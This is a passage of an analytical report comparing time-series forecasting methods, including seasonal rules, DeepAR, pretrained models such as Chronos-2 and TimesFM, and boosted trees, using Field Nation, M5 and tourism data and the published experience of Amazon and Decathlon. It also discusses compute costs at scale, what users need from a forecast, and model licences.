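Over all customers, the agreement between the methods' rankings on point forecasts and on intervals was 0.39, and the best method on point forecasts came 11th on intervals. The researchers built conformal intervals for every method from its own past errors, so their comparison doesn't test the quantiles that DeepAR or TimesFM produce themselves.

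The 95% intervals missed about a quarter of outcomes for customers with irregular orders, five times as many as they should. Short records probably contribute. At the last test date, a customer has at most seven earlier dates with six forecasts each, or 42 past errors, so the interval depends on the one or two largest errors. If a customer places an exceptional order every few years, those errors may not include one from such an order. Islam and Mohammed found the problem in their own system only when they scored the intervals separately.

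### Choosing a method for each customer

For each customer, Field Nation's system scores all the methods on earlier dates, discards those with too few scores or too much bias, and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed replayed this procedure on the 5,832 combinations with enough earlier dates. The average RMSSE was 0.946 for the seasonal rule and 0.724 for the selection procedure. Picking the single best method each time with hindsight would have given 0.540, so the procedure achieved 55% of the improvement over the seasonal rule that hindsight would have allowed.

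Most of that gain came from replacing the seasonal rule with almost any strong method. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history, and the seasonal rule for the rest, achieved 52%, or an RMSSE of about 0.735. The best method that could forecast every customer achieved 54%. The selection procedure also averages three forecasts, which may explain some of its small lead. A company without such a procedure would lose little by choosing one good global or pretrained model.

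The hindsight figure also exaggerates what selection could achieve. If 24 methods were equally good and their scores on a six-month test differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10%, the top-scoring method would still score about 19% better than average, and no procedure could have identified it beforehand.

An early version of this analysis found the selection procedure much worse than the seasonal rule because of a scaling mistake. The researchers had divided the combined forecast's error by the naive forecast's mean absolute error instead of its root mean squared error, which is always larger, so the combined forecast looked worse than it was. They disclosed the mistake. A company that compares its own combinations with single models could easily repeat it.

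### The same protocol on M5 and tourism data

Islam and Mohammed applied the protocol to the M5 sales data, summed by month, to see whether the reversal was specific to their company. They compared a similar seasonal rule with six simple methods. The rule ranked first for total sales and for the totals of the ten stores, but last for single products in single stores, where all six other methods were significantly better.

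After five pretrained models were added to the comparison, one of them, FlowState, became the best method on total sales. The rule came second of 12, significantly behind FlowState, and was again last on single products. The best method on single products was exponential smoothing with a damped trend, narrowly ahead of TimesFM-2.5 and FlowState, even though the pretrained models may have been trained on the M5 data.

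In the M5 competition itself, the best entries improved forecasts most for total sales and very little for single products, which appears to contradict the replication. The results differ because the two tested different methods. The M5 winners used price and event data and trained models on thousands of series, so they could improve on a simple forecast of a smooth total. The replication included no boosted trees and no networks trained on the M5 data, so it can't show how the seasonal rule compares with them.

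Two other findings also held on M5. The selection procedure achieved 65% of the possible gain, and the 95% intervals again covered too few outcomes, 86% for smooth products and 68% for lumpy ones. The weak link between point and interval accuracy appeared only in Field Nation's data. On M5, the rankings by point accuracy and by interval accuracy agreed closely (0.89), with or without the pretrained models.

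The third data set was monthly visitor nights in Australia, split into 304 series by region and purpose of travel. These series are already smooth, so adding them up cancels little noise. The seasonal rule ranked first of seven methods on the national total and last on the separate series, but only one method was significantly better on the separate series. When the researchers cut M5 down to 304 series, three to six of the other methods were still significantly better than the rule, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the difference between the two data sets.

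### How Amazon and Decathlon replaced their models

Amazon used classical models, then trees, before moving to a single global neural network. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*, the company used textbook time-series methods in 2008 and had to add separate components for seasonal products, price cuts and uncertainty, which made the system very hard to maintain. A random forest trained on all products together replaced much of that system, but people still had to design its inputs.

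The first neural networks, built in 2014 and 2015, did not outperform the forest. A feed-forward network did once the team trained it on quantile loss over several horizons, the measure they cared about, though it still used the forest's hand-made inputs. Later networks learned from the raw series, and one model structure outperformed a dozen older systems. Amazon Science credits the feed-forward network with a 15-fold improvement in accuracy but gives neither the measure nor the baseline, so the figure can't be compared with other results.

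The sporting goods retailer Decathlon now forecasts demand with a pretrained model, Chronos-2. *How Decathlon runs demand forecasting at scale with Chronos-2* (Bruned, Giruzzi and colleagues) reports that from 2021 the company used DeepAR for the first 16 weeks and exponential smoothing for the rest of the year, and from 2024 it used the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). Decathlon then tested several pretrained models on about 25,000 products at 101 successive dates. Chronos-2 matched or beat the existing system without further training, and fine-tuning lowered its error by several more percentage points. A notice for a talk by Decathlon staff (Decathlon, 2026) confirms that the company uses Chronos-2.

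In South-East Asia, the WAPE for the next 12 weeks fell from 39% to 28%, and in Latin America it fell from 53% to 38%. Bruned and colleagues compared against a "legacy forecasting tool" that they don't identify, so their results don't show how much better Chronos-2 is than a well-run TFT.

The saving in labour is clearer. Decathlon fine-tunes Chronos-2 every six months, but it retrained the older networks every week. Launching forecasts in a new region takes two to three months instead of about six. The TFT needed at most 15 minutes of computing a week for 25,000 products, including retraining, so computing was never the main cost. A weekly Chronos-2 run costs about $0.03. Other models still perform better on roughly 40% of products, and the company plans to combine several.

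In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, the blogger shako (2026), who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and the payments company Stripe, doubts that pretrained models will take over. Shako notes that the best of them cut the error of seasonal naive by only about a third on fev-bench, concludes that most series contain little structure to learn, and reports that running off-the-shelf models on each series was never enough in production. If noise causes most of the baseline's error, a third may be close to the maximum possible gain, which is a stronger argument against building ever larger models than against using one that already exists.

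### Computing and retraining at scale

Computing matters more for companies with millions of series. Lokad, a French company that sells supply-chain software, estimates that Walmart manages more than 100 million combinations of product and store. Lokad's clients typically allow about two hours a day to update all their forecasts. The table shows how many processors each method would need to forecast 100 million series in that time. The times for most methods come from Ebrahim and colleagues, who forecast 12 steps ahead from 96 monthly values. The Chronos-2 figure uses the speed given in Amazon's documentation for the model, over 300 series a second on one data-centre graphics processor.

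| Method | Milliseconds per series | Needed to finish in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.8 | 39 processor cores |
| Theta | 9.1 | 126 cores |
| Automatic ETS | 107 | about 1,500 cores |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2,370 | about 33,000 cores |
| TimesFM-3 | 25 | about 350 consumer graphics processors |
| Chronos-2 | about 3 | about 46 data-centre graphics processors |

These are minimum figures, because several years of daily sales would take longer to process. Automatic ARIMA takes the most computing time here because its software searches for a new model form for every series, although it is often described as needing little computation. A company could avoid much of this computation by keeping the chosen form for several months.

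The main computational burden of boosted trees is training. Wellens, Udenio and Boute calculate in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* that the M5 winner's 220 models contain 660,000 trees, and that the same design would need 231,000 models for Walmart's 10,500 stores. One store's model takes 10 to 20 minutes to train on 3,049 products. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the full design needs between about 10,000 and 20,000 server hours at that number of products per store, but a store may offer 200,000.

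Most of this computation comes from the winner's design rather than from boosted trees in general. Wellens and colleagues trained a few models from scratch and adapted them to the other stores, which cut training time by about 25% with similar accuracy. They report that most retailers retrain from scratch when new data or products arrive.

Lokad took sixth place in the M5 uncertainty contest with a small parametric model. It estimated patterns by weekday, day of the month and month for each combination of store and category, and added a two-parameter model for each product. Products in the same store and category therefore shared seasonal patterns, as in a global model. Vermorel, in *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, says this model ranked first for forecasts of individual products in individual stores. Lokad also argues that such a model behaves better in production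 and is easier to change in a crisis. This is plausible, since a forecaster can see what each parameter does, but Lokad sells this approach and offers no measurements to support the claim.

### What users need from a forecast

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that shops order in fixed packs. Forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order if a shop has no stock, sells three units a week and must buy packs of eight. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products could be ordered individually, and the most common pack size was 12. Kolassa works for SAP, which sells forecasting software, so he has little reason to play down the value of accuracy.

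Decathlon reports that each percentage point cut from the 12-week WAPE saves 0.3 days of inventory and raises sales by about 0.12%. Its planners use their forecasts to buy from manufacturers for a whole region, where one pack makes little difference, whereas Kolassa was writing about daily deliveries to a single shop.

Practitioners also disagree about how well competition data represent their work. Seaman and Bowman, who worked for Walmart, which supplied the data, say in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart* (2022) that M5 "closely parallels" the difficulties of industrial forecasting. Lokad disagrees because the M5 data did not include stock levels. If a shelf is empty, sales are zero whatever the demand, and a model trained on those sales will forecast too little demand. Kolassa adds that Walmart relies less on promotions than most retailers, which made its sales easier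 for exponential smoothing to forecast.

Capacity planners need to forecast the upper end of the demand distribution. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, write that Google builds its data centres to handle the 95th percentile of forecast demand or higher, and that these quantiles often matter more than the point forecast. Google checks its forecast intervals against past outcomes and sometimes builds them from those outcomes. Its pretrained model, TimesFM-3, outputs nothing above the 90th percentile, so planners using it would have to estimate the tail separately. Fry and Brundage also report considerable success from moving to global models, though no single method suited all of Google's series. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses forecasts for similar purposes, such as automatically scaling its database services (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026, *From Big Time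 Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*).

Users must also be able to question a forecast. Kolassa warns that a handful of absurd forecasts among millions can destroy trust in the whole system, after which people adjust the numbers or make their own. Non-experts usually want to see how much the season, the price and a promotion each contribute. A parametric model shows this directly. Software can estimate each input's contribution for boosted trees, but Kolassa finds the results hard for non-experts to interpret. Pretrained models are harder still to question, because there is nothing to inspect when a model such as TimesFM-3 forecasts badly, as Ebrahim and colleagues point out. Decathlon staff resisted "black box" forecasts, according to a conference report by the consultancy Artefact (2024), and the company was working on showing them part of the reasoning.

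### Commercial interests and licences

Most of these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. AWS staff, including Ansari and Shchur, who helped develop Chronos-2, co-wrote the Decathlon article, and AWS sells the computing services that run the model. Salesforce's *Introducing Moirai 2.0* promotes the company's own model, and Salesforce also launched the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. Lokad and SAP sell forecasting to retailers. Field Nation's study is more credible than a success story because the company sells no forecasting software and its own rule ranked near the bottom.

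Few companies publish accounts of their forecasting systems, and those that do rarely describe failures. Amazon Science mentions the networks that performed worse than the random forest only as a step towards the ones that beat it. Decathlon replaced its older networks with newer models, but none of these companies describes returning from a network or pretrained model to a simpler method, though others may have done so. Their accounts show that networks and pretrained models can work at scale, but not how often they do.

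A licence can rule out a model regardless of its accuracy. Google Research's non-commercial licence for TimesFM-3 requires separate terms for any "commercial or production activity". IBM's small pretrained model TTM-R3 also has a non-commercial licence, according to IBM Research's *ttm-r3*. The weights of TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. When Google Research announced TimesFM-3 in August 2026, it promised to add the model to BigQuery, Google's commercial data service, within weeks.
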